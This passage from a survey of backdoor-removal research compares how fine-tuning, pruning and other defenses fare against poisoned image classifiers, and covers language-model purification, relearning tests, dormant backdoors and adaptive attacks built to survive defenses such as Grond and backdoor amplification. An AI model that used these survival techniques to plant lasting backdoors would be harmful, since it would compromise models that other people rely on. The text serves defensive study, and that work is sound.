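Xu and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 10% and varied the attack, using BackdoorBench's code with CIFAR-10 and PreAct-ResNet18. They counted a backdoor as cleared if residual ASR was 5% or less and the model was still usable. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared BadNets in all 33 runs. Against Blended, LF, FTrojanNN (which hides its trigger in an image's frequencies) and Refool (which imitates a reflection in glass), the same three methods cleared the backdoor in 1 of 69 runs.

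This gap is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a good result against BadNets is weak evidence that a defense will work against other attacks. Fine-tuning lowered the clean accuracy of models attacked with Blended by only 0.62 points, but it did not remove the backdoor.

ANP cleared 21 of 23 victims of those four attacks, and all 11 BadNets victims. It lost between 6 and 7 points of clean accuracy in each case, so it would rank well behind fine-tuning on accuracy loss. BackdoorBench uses ASR to choose the pruning threshold, but ANP's success didn't depend on this, because it cleared the same number of victims under Xu and colleagues' rule, which never uses ASR.

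BadNets isn't the easiest attack for every method. CLP, a pruning method that needs no data, cleared fewer than half of the BadNets victims but at least half of the FTrojanNN victims. Neural Cleanse cleared at least half of the LF and FTrojanNN victims, even though it looks for small triggers and both attacks alter the whole image.

Trigger size doesn't explain the fine-tuning results either. Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool all spread their triggers across the image, but so do WaNet and SIG, which fine-tuning often works against. Wu and colleagues' explanation, based on how well the victim model fits clean data, accounts for the results somewhat better. The table compares each victim with a never-poisoned model trained by the same recipe, which has no working backdoor.

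| Attack at 10% | Victim's clean accuracy | Gap to its twin | Result of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 84.58% | 9.25 points | Each cleared at least half of its runs |
| BadNets | 91.64% | 2.07 points | Cleared 33 of 33 |
| Refool | 92.06% | 1.68 points | Almost always failed |
| WaNet | 90.05% | 1.45 points | Cleared 21 of 24 |
| LF | 93.36% | 0.56 points | Almost always failed |
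| Blended | 93.41% | 0.43 points | Almost always failed |
| FTrojanNN | 93.46% | 0.38 points | Almost always failed |

The three attacks that do the least damage to clean accuracy are all hard to remove, and the two that do the most damage are easier. This matches the account, since fine-tuning has more to correct in a damaged victim. Refool and WaNet fit less well. WaNet's gap looks small because its twin is poorly trained, at 91.50%, but poor training doesn't explain Refool's result.

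Another experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that lower accuracy makes a backdoor easier to remove. Xu and colleagues retrained the BadNets victim models without lowering the learning rate toward the end of training, which left them less accurate. The three methods had previously succeeded in every run and, if the idea were right, should have done so again, but they removed the backdoor in only 15 of 33 runs. The difficulty of removing a backdoor evidently depends on the attacker's training recipe as well as on the attack type and poisoning rate.

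Clean-label attacks pose a separate difficulty. The main example in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests is Narcissus, which reached an ASR of about 82% to 84% on undefended DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 models, but only 47% on a vision transformer. NAD cut the ASR of some patch and overlay attacks to 1% or less while keeping 60% to 70% clean accuracy, but Narcissus was much harder to stop. Trap and Replace offered the best compromise against it, with about 22% ASR and 53% clean accuracy, but this defense has to control training from the start.

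### When the same rate means a different attack

Some attacks fail to plant a backdoor at low poisoning rates. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, WaNet at 0.5% poisoning had an ASR of only 16.56% on CIFAR-10 before any defense. All seven defenses then reduced it to between 0.43% and 1.22%, but these low figures mostly reflect a weak attack. On GTSRB, the label-consistent attack never reached 10% ASR, and the researchers left it out. Including weak attacks in an average makes every defense look better, but excluding them changes which attacks the average covers.

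Xu and colleagues handle this by counting a backdoor as installed only if its ASR is at least 90%, and they discard a group of victims if most of them miss that mark. At 1% poisoning, Blended passed in all five runs and LF in none. BadNets failed in all ten runs, five with each of two training schedules. In the FST experiments, however, BadNets had an ASR of 100% at both 1% and 0.5% poisoning. Both teams used BackdoorBench's attack code on CIFAR-10, so using the same attack, dataset and poisoning rate doesn't guarantee an equally strong backdoor.

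The averages from Abad and colleagues include many models whose backdoors were weak before any defense. On CIFAR-100, the undefended ASR on the three convolutional networks averaged 37% to 51% for Blended and 34% to 48% for WaNet. An average residual ASR of 25% is less impressive from that starting point than from the 98% typical of BadNets. A threshold like Xu and colleagues' would exclude these weak backdoors, but it would also remove most evidence about very low poisoning rates, where a real attacker might accept a trigger that works half the time.

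Poisoning rates are also hard to compare across datasets, because the same percentage means different numbers of poisoned images in datasets of different sizes. The last column of this table gives the highest poisoning rate a clean-label attacker can reach by poisoning the entire target class.

| Dataset | Training images | Poisoned at 0.5% | Poisoned at 5% | Clean-label maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
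| GTSRB | 39,209 | 196 | 1,960 | Depends on the class |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | about 6,400 | about 64,000 | about 0.1% |

A clean-label attack at a 0.5% poisoning rate poisons 5% of target-class images on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100, and 100% on Tiny ImageNet, so it makes little sense to treat the rates as equivalent when comparing these results. For language models, the number of poisoned samples mattered more than the percentage, but none of the image experiments here separates the two. Papers could at least report the number of poisoned images and their share of the target class alongside the rate.

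The effect of poisoning rate can even change direction between datasets. The FST experiments tested natural gradient fine-tuning on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. As the BadNets poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, ASR after the defense rose from 2.58% to 10.16% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 55.39% to 27.02% on Tiny ImageNet. The attack worked almost perfectly before the defense in all four cases, so a weak backdoor can't explain the reversal. The Tiny ImageNet tests also used a pretrained transformer instead of a ResNet-18, so either the network or the dataset could have caused it.

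Poisoning rate also affects the loss in clean accuracy. When Xu and colleagues raised the BadNets rate from 5% to 20%, the loss shrank for all eight defenses they tested. Over the same range, the loss from fine-tuning grew from 0.48 to 1.22 points with Blended and from 0.31 to 1.26 with LF. Heavy BadNets poisoning lowers the victim model's own accuracy more than the other two attacks do, so a defense has less accuracy left to lose. Xu and colleagues had predicted the opposite for all three attacks and arrived at this explanation only after seeing the results.

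## How the defender's data, settings and random seed change the result

A benchmark result depends on the defender's setup as well as the attack. Changing the defender's clean images, strength setting or random seed can turn a successful purification into a failed one.

### Where the clean images come from

Most benchmarks give the defender clean images from the victim's own training set. Someone who downloads a checkpoint rarely has those and may have to use similar pictures from elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, fixed the clean set at 5% of the size of the original training set and varied its source:

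- **Seen:** images that the victim trained on, selected with perfect knowledge of which ones the attacker had poisoned.
- **Reserved:** images from the same dataset that the victim never trained on.
- **Brightness:** images with changes in brightness that the victim did not meet in training.
- **Synthetic:** images from a generative model.
- **External:** ImageNet photographs shrunk to CIFAR-10's size, for CIFAR-10 only.

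The experiments used BackdoorBench's code and seven attacks (BadNets, Blended, WaNet, LF, Input-Aware, SSBA and SIG), all at a 10% poisoning rate. They tested seven defenses: fine-tuning, NAD, ANP, FT-SAM, FST, SAU and NPD, which adds a small trainable layer to filter out the trigger's effect. The table shows results for six of these defenses against BadNets on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. The last column shows results with GIC, a remedy described below.

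| Defense | Reserved | Brightness | Synthetic | External | External with GIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03%, 1.28% | 86.91%, 0.28% | 88.44%, 0.46% | 82.74%, 0.00% | 86.48%, 0.01% |
| NPD | 87.85%, 0.20% | 87.58%, 0.38% | 87.30%, 1.00% | 84.33%, 0.11% | 86.06%, 0.08% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72%, 1.90% | 88.23%, 1.57% | 86.19%, 3.23% | 76.42%, 1.67% | 85.06%, 1.14% |
| FT-SAM | 90.20%, 1.22% | 89.72%, 1.58% | 87.82%, 0.83% | 79.66%, 0.80% | 86.99%, 1.31% |
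| FST | 86.53%, 0.23% | 86.31%, 0.53% | 85.04%, 0.29% | 77.55%, 0.29% | 84.35%, 1.02% |
| SAU | 86.79%, 0.68% | 87.58%, 1.73% | 88.50%, 0.42% | 79.87%, 0.78% | 83.98%, 1.22% |

Every defense removed this easy backdoor with every kind of data, so the data source mainly affected accuracy and how the defenses ranked on it. FT-SAM had the highest accuracy with reserved images but came fourth with external ones, while NPD rose from fourth to first. Switching from reserved to external images lowered accuracy by 12.3 points for fine-tuning and 3.5 for NPD. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the model each method changes, since ANP and NPD leave most of the weights unchanged. SAU was an exception to the general pattern and did better with synthetic images than with reserved ones.

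Clean accuracy can fall much further on harder datasets. With synthetic images on Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.04%, but the repaired model classified only 15.39% of clean images correctly.

Seen images preserved accuracy best, but they could also make a backdoor harder to remove. Fine-tuning on them worked poorly against Blended, and unseen images improved the result. This fits the earlier explanation that fine-tuning hardly changes a model that already fits its clean data. Benchmarks that use seen images therefore probably overstate the accuracy a real user would keep, and may understate how well fine-tuning removes some backdoors. Unseen images didn't help consistently, though, and sometimes made ASR more variable against attacks where seen images already worked well.

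### Adjusting the images to suit the victim

Wei and colleagues' remedy, guided input calibration (GIC), alters the clean images before purification begins. It looks for a transformation $g$ that makes the victim $f$ more confident in each image's correct label:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g(x)-x\|_p\le\delta$$

The reasoning is that a model is most confident about images like those it trained on, so changing new images to raise its confidence should make them resemble the training images. In the experiments, $g$ added a separate small change to each image.

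On BadNets, GIC raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of six defenses and four unseen data sources. ASR also rose in 15 of them, but always by less than one percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet, GIC raised FT-SAM's accuracy from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still well below that of a normal model. GIC does little to help remove the backdoor. For example, when FT-SAM was used with external images against Blended, ASR was 10.07% without GIC and 10.47% with it.

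The method has an obvious risk. For images of the target class, adding something like the trigger is an easy way to raise the victim's confidence. Wei and colleagues prove a bound for a two-class model, but it does not rule this out. If an adjusted image $g(x)$ and a training image $x'$ receive the same confidence $p$, the distance $d$ between their feature vectors satisfies

$$d^2\le 4\left(M^2-\frac{s^2}{\|W\|^2}\right),\qquad s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

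where $W$ is the classifier's weights and $M$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have. Equal confidence means that the two feature vectors reach equally far in the direction of $W$, so they can differ only in the other directions. At $p=0.5$ the logarithm is zero and the bound allows any distance. It tightens as confidence grows. However, $x'$ can be any training image, including a poisoned one, so an adjusted image could satisfy the bound by resembling a triggered image. The better evidence is experimental. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change, report that the adjusted images show no signs of poisoning, and found only small changes in ASR.

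### How much clean data the defender has

Xu and colleagues varied the defender's clean data from 1% to 100% of CIFAR-10's training set. They measured accuracy loss on models with no working backdoor, so that removing a backdoor could not contribute to the loss. They then counted how many backdoors were removed from matching models attacked with BadNets. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels in most layers, and fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.02.

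| Clean-data budget | Fine-pruning: accuracy loss | Fine-pruning: backdoors cleared | Fine-tuning: accuracy loss | Fine-tuning: backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 (a gain) | 10 of 10 |

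The papers that introduced fine-pruning, ANP, NAD and Neural Cleanse reported clean accuracy losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points for their own methods. Changing only the defender's data budget shifted fine-pruning's loss across almost that whole range, so accuracy losses from papers with different budgets are not comparable. Pruning damages a network even if it has no backdoor, and the defender needs data to repair it. When Xu and colleagues pruned 60% of a clean network, it lost 27.83 points with 1% of the data for recovery and 1.10 points with all of it.

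Fine-tuning shows a different pattern because the number of passes over the data was fixed. A defender with 500 images takes far fewer training steps than one with 50,000, so the model also gets less fine-tuning. With 1% of the data, fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by only 0.28 points, but it removed no backdoors. This experiment can't show whether fine-tuning needed more images or just more steps.

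### How strongly the defense runs

At a fixed 5% budget, Xu and colleagues ran several strengths of the same methods on 14 BadNets victims.

| Method and setting | Victims cleared, of 14 | Mean residual ASR | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 0 | 85.6% | 0.552 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 1 | 61.3% | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 14 | 1.8% | 0.952 |
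| Fine-pruning, 20% of channels | 10 | 6.2% | 0.945 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 14 | 1.6% | 0.963 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 14 | 1.4% | 0.958 |

Fine-tuning could appear nearly useless or competitive with fine-pruning in a benchmark, depending on the learning rate. NAD was just as sensitive to how its teacher model was fine-tuned. With a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher kept its backdoor and NAD cleared none of the 14 victims, but at 0.05 NAD cleared 13. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that the pruning methods were similarly sensitive to their settings.

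BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold by discarding those that lower accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, then keeping the one with the lowest test-set ASR. Xu and colleagues applied the same accuracy limit but kept the remaining threshold that pruned most, without using ASR. This change raised the accuracy loss on never-poisoned models from 2.49 to 6.44 points with the BadNets recipe.

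The increase occurs because never-poisoned models had an ASR of 0.66% to 0.90%, all from chance mistakes, so BackdoorBench was choosing among thresholds based on noise. Sometimes the chosen threshold pruned nothing, and in one run it pruned enough to lower accuracy by 8.84 points. The two rules picked the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored models, compared with 35 of 110 on never-poisoned ones. Choosing by ASR therefore mostly hid ANP's effect on clean models.

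The limit on accuracy loss has a larger effect on backdoor removal. When Xu and colleagues allowed their own version of ANP to lose at most 2 points of accuracy, it removed the backdoor from 3 of 14 models attacked with BadNets and left a mean ASR of 51%. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons removed it from 5 of 8, but lowered accuracy by 7.67 points on average and destroyed two of the models.

### Repeating the same experiment

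Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each of their defenses, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated widely for more than half. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how well a defense removes the backdoor, though a fair one to clean accuracy, at least at this low poisoning rate.

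They recommend reporting an average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation. A count of successful runs also helps, because removal often either works or fails. In Xu and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning at 20% removed the backdoor from 10 of the 14 victim models, but the worst of the other four still had an ASR of 31.8%. The mean ASR was 6.2%, which on its own would suggest a faint backdoor in every model.

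Some of the variation comes from training the victim model, before any defense is applied. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet victims with different seeds at a 10% poisoning rate. Eight had an ASR of at least 93.8%, but the other three reached only 36.9%, 64.1% and 75.1%, though their clean accuracy was normal. A benchmark with only one WaNet victim could easily have tested its defenses on one of those three.

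A defense can also damage a model that was never poisoned. In one set of five such models, SAU reduced one to 50.6% accuracy. The average loss was 10.67 points with that run and 2.41 without it. Xu and colleagues excluded that run after seeing the result but published both averages, so readers can decide whether one failure in five is an outlier or a reason to avoid the method.

The choice of clean examples may matter even more for language models. Xu and colleagues tested Fine-mixing, which blends a backdoored model's weights with those of the original pretrained model and then fine-tunes the result. They ran it three times on a 7-billion-parameter model, each time with a different random sample of 2,000 clean examples. All three runs removed the backdoor, but the model's score on the MMLU exam rose by 0.45 points in the first run, fell by 8.60 in the second and rose by 0.70 in the third.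 The researchers attribute these differences to which examples were sampled. Unstable training could also have contributed, since the training loss briefly spiked in three of their 14 Fine-mixing runs.

### When two implementations disagree

Fine-tuning cleared BadNets in all 11 runs in BackdoorBench but in only 1 of 8 in Xu and colleagues' own code, although both fine-tuned with the same learning rate, number of passes and clean-data budget. Mean ASR after fine-tuning was 1.5% in BackdoorBench and 36.9% in Xu and colleagues' code. The two setups also used different poisoning rates (10% and 5%) and slightly different versions of ResNet-18, but how the victim model was trained seems to matter most. BackdoorBench trained its victims for 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01, while Xu and colleagues used 40 passes at 0.1.

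When they rebuilt three victims with BackdoorBench's training schedule and defended them with their own code, fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 2.0%. When they changed the learning rate but kept 40 passes, fine-tuning cleared only one victim of three. They did not test 100 passes at the higher learning rate, so the number of passes could explain all of the difference or only part of it.

Other disagreements come from mistakes. Xu and colleagues report that their code had used the same random seed to pick the attacker's poisoned images and the defender's clean ones, so the defender fine-tuned on exactly the images that the attacker had mislabeled, now with correct labels. Fixing this reduced the number of successful removals on their main CIFAR-10 grid from 47 to 37 out of 48.

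Their first version of fine-pruning set the pruned weights to zero but then let fine-tuning make them nonzero again. Their first version of Neural Cleanse could not produce a pattern as bright as the real BadNets patch, so it detected only 9 of 14 backdoored models. After the correction it detected all 14, and mean residual ASR fell from 36.8% to 0.8%. A results table would not show these errors, and a reader would have attributed their effects to the method.

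### Default settings or equal tuning

Abad and colleagues ran every defense with the default settings in its published code, which they consider the only fair and realistic option. They acknowledge that this probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Their guidelines allow tuning if every defense in the comparison gets the same amount.

Default settings require no knowledge of the trigger, and testing with them shows what users get when they run the code as downloaded. But the defaults also reflect choices the developers made for particular datasets and attacks. Abad and colleagues measured how far each defense's ASR on a dataset differed from its average across three datasets, and found that most defenses varied considerably. Their measure ignores accuracy, so a bad defense can score well. I-BAU was among the most consistent defenses, but it reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K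 to nearly zero.

Equal tuning is the better way to decide which method is stronger, provided the tuning uses only what a defender would have. An equal number of trials still favors simple methods, because fine-tuning has fewer settings than ANP and the trials cover more of their range. The rule for choosing among settings also matters. A defender who chose the learning rate with the best clean accuracy would pick 0.01 for fine-tuning, a rate that cleared no victims in Xu and colleagues' tests.

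Choosing the strongest setting within an accuracy limit avoids that problem, but the comparison then depends on the limit. With a 2-point limit, fine-tuning would stop at a learning rate of 0.02 and clear 1 of the 14 victims, while fine-pruning would stop at 20% and clear 10. With a 5-point limit, both could use their strongest tested setting and clear all 14. Fine-tuning would lose about 4.3 points of accuracy and fine-pruning about 3.4.

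## Whether low attack success means the backdoor is gone

Every result so far comes from testing a model straight after purification with the attacker's original trigger. A low ASR on that test shows the trigger no longer works. The backdoor may be gone, or most of it may still be in the weights, where a small change could make it work again. Since 2024, several groups have tried to distinguish these cases, mostly by checking how easily the backdoor comes back.

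### Teaching the trigger again

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether purified models quickly relearned the backdoor. They trained each model for five more passes on a small set of images, nearly all of them clean and a few carrying the trigger and the attacker's label. On CIFAR-10, the set had 1,000 images, one to ten of them triggered, depending on the attack. If ASR rose sharply again, they took it as a sign that purification had left part of the backdoor behind.

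They tested five defenses: ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. For reference, they also included a model that had never been poisoned and one that had gone through "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger, stamps it on a tenth of the clean images, keeps the true labels and fine-tunes the backdoored model on the result. No real defender could do this, but it shows what a defense might achieve with perfect information.

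The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. The last row is their own defense, described below.

| Model | Mean ASR before relearning | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Label-consistent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
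| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Before relearning, FST's models had the same average ASR as the never-poisoned one. Afterward, the BadNets trigger worked on every image.

Purification does sometimes seem to remove a backdoor for good, so Min and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that models purified with existing methods all quickly regain it. When they lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, ANP reduced the ASR of the Blended attack to 0.29% and FST reduced it to 0.00%. After relearning, the ASR was 0.82% for ANP's model and 99.90% for FST's. The ordinary ASR, measured before relearning, could not be used to tell which model would regain the backdoor.

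### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the victim, $W_0$, with those of the purified model, $W_1$:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

They measured ASR as $t$ went from 0 to 1. With the ordinary defenses, ASR rose above 20% once the victim's weights made up more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, it stayed low until their share passed 80%. They infer that ordinary purification stops at the first weights where the trigger fails, which are still close to the victim's, so a little training brings the backdoor back.

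Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), pushes the model further away. It trains on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labeled, and solves

$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \ell\!\left(f\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x\right),\,y\right)$$

At each step, PAM computes the gradient at a point a distance $\rho$ back toward the victim model, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies it to the current weights. On the Blended victim, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut ASR after relearning from 33.29% to 0.30%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 91.99%.

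That fits the distance account, although a larger $\rho$ could also make the defense stronger. In a second, more informative experiment, Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's triggers with sharpness-aware minimization, which also computes gradients at shifted weights but doesn't direct the shift toward the victim. After relearning, ASR was at least 92% on all four attacks, so the direction of the shift seems to matter.

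Min and colleagues report that PAM lowers clean accuracy by around 2 points. This is right for CIFAR-10, but the average loss was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet, where exact purification lost 2.4. On CIFAR-10 they also matched $\rho$ to the attack, using one value for Blended and SSBA and another for BadNets and the label-consistent attack. Li and colleagues did the same with NAD's strength setting.

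PAM did much worse when another group tested it. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* ran the relearning test on ten attacks, again with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. PAM's models averaged 45.18% ASR afterward and had lost about 7 points of clean accuracy. The paper attributes this to BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when triggered and clean images produce similar features, as with Refool, SIG and Narcissus.

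This can't be the whole explanation, because PAM also reached 58.10% on BadNets, compared with 3.90% in the original study. On the same attack, ANP fell from 100% in the original study to 3.60% here. Presumably the two groups trained the victim models, ran the defenses, or ran the test differently. A relearning score is therefore no more comparable across papers than an ordinary ASR.

The 2026 paper proposes BI-BAU, a form of adversarial training. It searches for image changes that affect the network's features as the backdoor does but leave the subject recognizable. It also penalizes changes to weights that matter for clean images, while pushing weights that matter for the backdoor away from their values in the victim model. In the version that doesn't need to know the target class, ASR after relearning averaged 12.48%, and accuracy fell by about 6 points. Most of the reduction in ASR comes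 from the terms BI-BAU adds to plain adversarial training. On a subset of four attacks, ASR ended at 65.67% with plain adversarial training and 5.50% with BI-BAU.

### A surviving backdoor or a quick lesson

Relearning itself teaches a model something about the trigger, so a high attack success rate afterward could mean only that the trigger is easy to learn. Min and colleagues control for this by including a model that was never poisoned. Its attack success rate averaged 2.7% after relearning, while models purified with the five existing defenses averaged between 84% and 98%. Relearning alone clearly doesn't explain a gap that large.

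It is less clear how much of a head start the purified models had. Min and colleagues used only five triggered images for BadNets because ten would also have raised a clean model's ASR significantly. For BadNets, the surviving backdoor may therefore reduce the number of triggered images an attacker needs by only a handful. Testing each model with several different numbers of triggered images would show how many it takes to raise its ASR.

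The control also lacks a step, because the never-poisoned model did not go through any defense. Pruning or adversarial training might itself make a network easier or harder to teach. The better control is the never-poisoned twin that Xu and colleagues use to measure accuracy loss: a model trained by the victim's recipe and put through the identical defense. Giving both models the same relearning would yield

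$$\text{surplus}=\text{ASR}_{\text{relearned}}\big(D(\text{victim})\big)-\text{ASR}_{\text{relearned}}\big(D(\text{twin})\big)$$

where $D$ is the defense. A surplus near zero would mean that the test had only taught a new backdoor. A large one would mean that the defended victim had kept something from the old one. Xu and colleagues point out that research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, already judges removal against a model retrained from scratch.

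Some results are hard to interpret without such a control. In the ten-attack comparison, the known-trigger baseline's attack success after relearning averaged 10.04% but reached 70.80% on Refool. Either knowing the trigger isn't enough to remove that backdoor, or almost any network can be taught Refool quickly. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it has no never-poisoned model. BI-BAU's 11.60% on Refool doesn't resolve the question either, since adversarial training may have made that model harder to teach.

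*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* retrained purified models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Fine-pruned models returned to a high ASR with 50 examples, while ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired by the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. This test has the same gap, because 50 examples might also teach the backdoor to a model that never had it.

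A very low attack success rate can also be misleading. On Blended, exact purification and PAM both had lower attack success than the never-poisoned model. These defenses train on triggered images, real or reconstructed, with correct labels. This can teach a model to ignore the trigger, but it doesn't necessarily return the model to the state it would have been in without the attack.

### Dormant backdoors and altered triggers

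Another way to look for a surviving backdoor is to look inside the network. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, identified the neurons in each victim that respond most to the trigger. They then compared how the same neurons respond to triggered images in the victim ($V$), the defended model ($D$) and a clean model ($C$). Their backdoor existence coefficient averages the result over $N$ layers:

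$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{l}_{D,V}-S^{l}_{C,V}}{1-S^{l}_{C,V}}$$

Here $S^l$ is the similarity between two models' responses at layer $l$. The coefficient is 1 for the victim model and 0 for the clean model. Many defended models with an ASR near zero still had a high coefficient. Zhu, Liang and Wu describe this as a dormant backdoor. FST had a notably high coefficient, perhaps because it works mainly by resetting the final classifier.

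They also searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again, either with full access to the defended model or only by sending it inputs and reading its scores. On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the full-access search raised average ASR across six defenses from 17% to 94%. The same search's results on clean models show that this increase is not conclusive evidence that the backdoor survived.

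| Network and dataset | Clean, full access | Defended, full access | Clean, queries only | Defended, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, backdoored or not. This ordinary weakness probably explains most of the "reactivation" in the first row. Some of the defended models also never lost their backdoors, since Neural Cleanse had no effect on four of the seven attacks. Without Neural Cleanse and NAD, the two weakest defenses, the query-only average drops to 58.5%, 1.5 points above the clean model. The Tiny ImageNet results, with gaps of 27 and 31 points, are much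 better evidence for dormant backdoors.

Min and colleagues had the same problem. The altered triggers they found at first also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty to the search for fooling a model that had undergone exact purification. With the penalty, ASR rose by 66.13 points on average on purified models and stayed low on clean ones. The penalty partly explains the low ASR on clean models, but they still found inputs that fool purified models and not clean ones, so the two must differ in some way related to the trigger.

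Internal similarity and relearning results sometimes conflict. The 2026 study of ten attacks also reports a rescaled version of the coefficient, on which higher values mean that more of the backdoor remains. For BadNets, ANP scored 0.62 and SAU 0.17, which suggests that SAU removed far more of the backdoor. After relearning, ANP's ASR was 3.60% and SAU's was 96.90%, which suggests the opposite. At least one of the two measures is a poor guide to whether a backdoor has survived, but these results don't show which.

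### Attacks built to survive purification

The tests above measure what a defense leaves behind after a standard attack, but an adaptive attacker prepares the model in advance. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) first tested 12 existing attacks and found that each failed against at least one defense that edits weights. Even attacks with invisible triggers tended to leave a few neurons that reacted far more strongly to the trigger than the rest, which pruning and fine-tuning could target.

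In their own attack, Grond, the attacker controls training and repeatedly suppresses the neurons that stand out, to spread the backdoor across the network. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack on pruning, described earlier, used a related idea. The table gives average ASR for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning.

| Attack | Before defense | After four pruning methods | After five fine-tuning methods |
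|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Blended | 100% | 39.7% | 62.0% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 84.5% | 64.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 93.4% |

FT-SAM, the best of the nine defenses, left every older attack with an ASR of 24% or less, but left Grond at 80.07%. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also added the spreading step to the older attacks and found that most of them became harder to remove, which suggests that the step, and not just Grond's trigger, makes a backdoor hard to remove. They ran the defenses at default settings, most with only 1% of the training data, so a defender willing to give up more accuracy might do better.

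An adaptive attack can also succeed by making the repair reduce clean accuracy. To test BI-BAU, its developers trained victim models to produce nearly the same features for triggered images as for clean images of the target class. BI-BAU still brought ASR down to 5.95%, and relearning raised it only to 7.70%, but clean accuracy fell by 17.61 points. The defense succeeded if judged by ASR alone, but few users would want the resulting model.

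Two other defenses appear to leave the attacker with no good option. OrthoPurify compares how a suspect model's weights have moved with how those of a briefly fine-tuned clean model moved, and removes the directions that differ. The attacker therefore used a penalty to keep the backdoor out of those directions. OrthoPurify still completely removed the backdoor trained with a mild penalty, and a slightly stronger penalty stopped the backdoor from forming. *Plato's Form* (2026), which purifies language models, tested an attacker who amplifies the backdoor in advance. The defense neutralized a backdoor amplified by a factor of 1.2, and a factor of 1.5 cut clean accuracy to 48.3%. In both cases the defense's own developers designed the attack, and an outsider with more to gain might find one they missed.

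## What published evaluations test, and what happens on ImageNet and vision transformers

Nearly all results so far come from small images and a few closely related networks. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and the network is usually a version of ResNet-18. Abad and colleagues counted how often published papers use such tests, then tested several defenses on more varied data and networks, including ImageNet-1K and a vision transformer. Most of the defenses failed on ImageNet-1K, although better settings would probably have prevented some of the failures.

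### What the papers test

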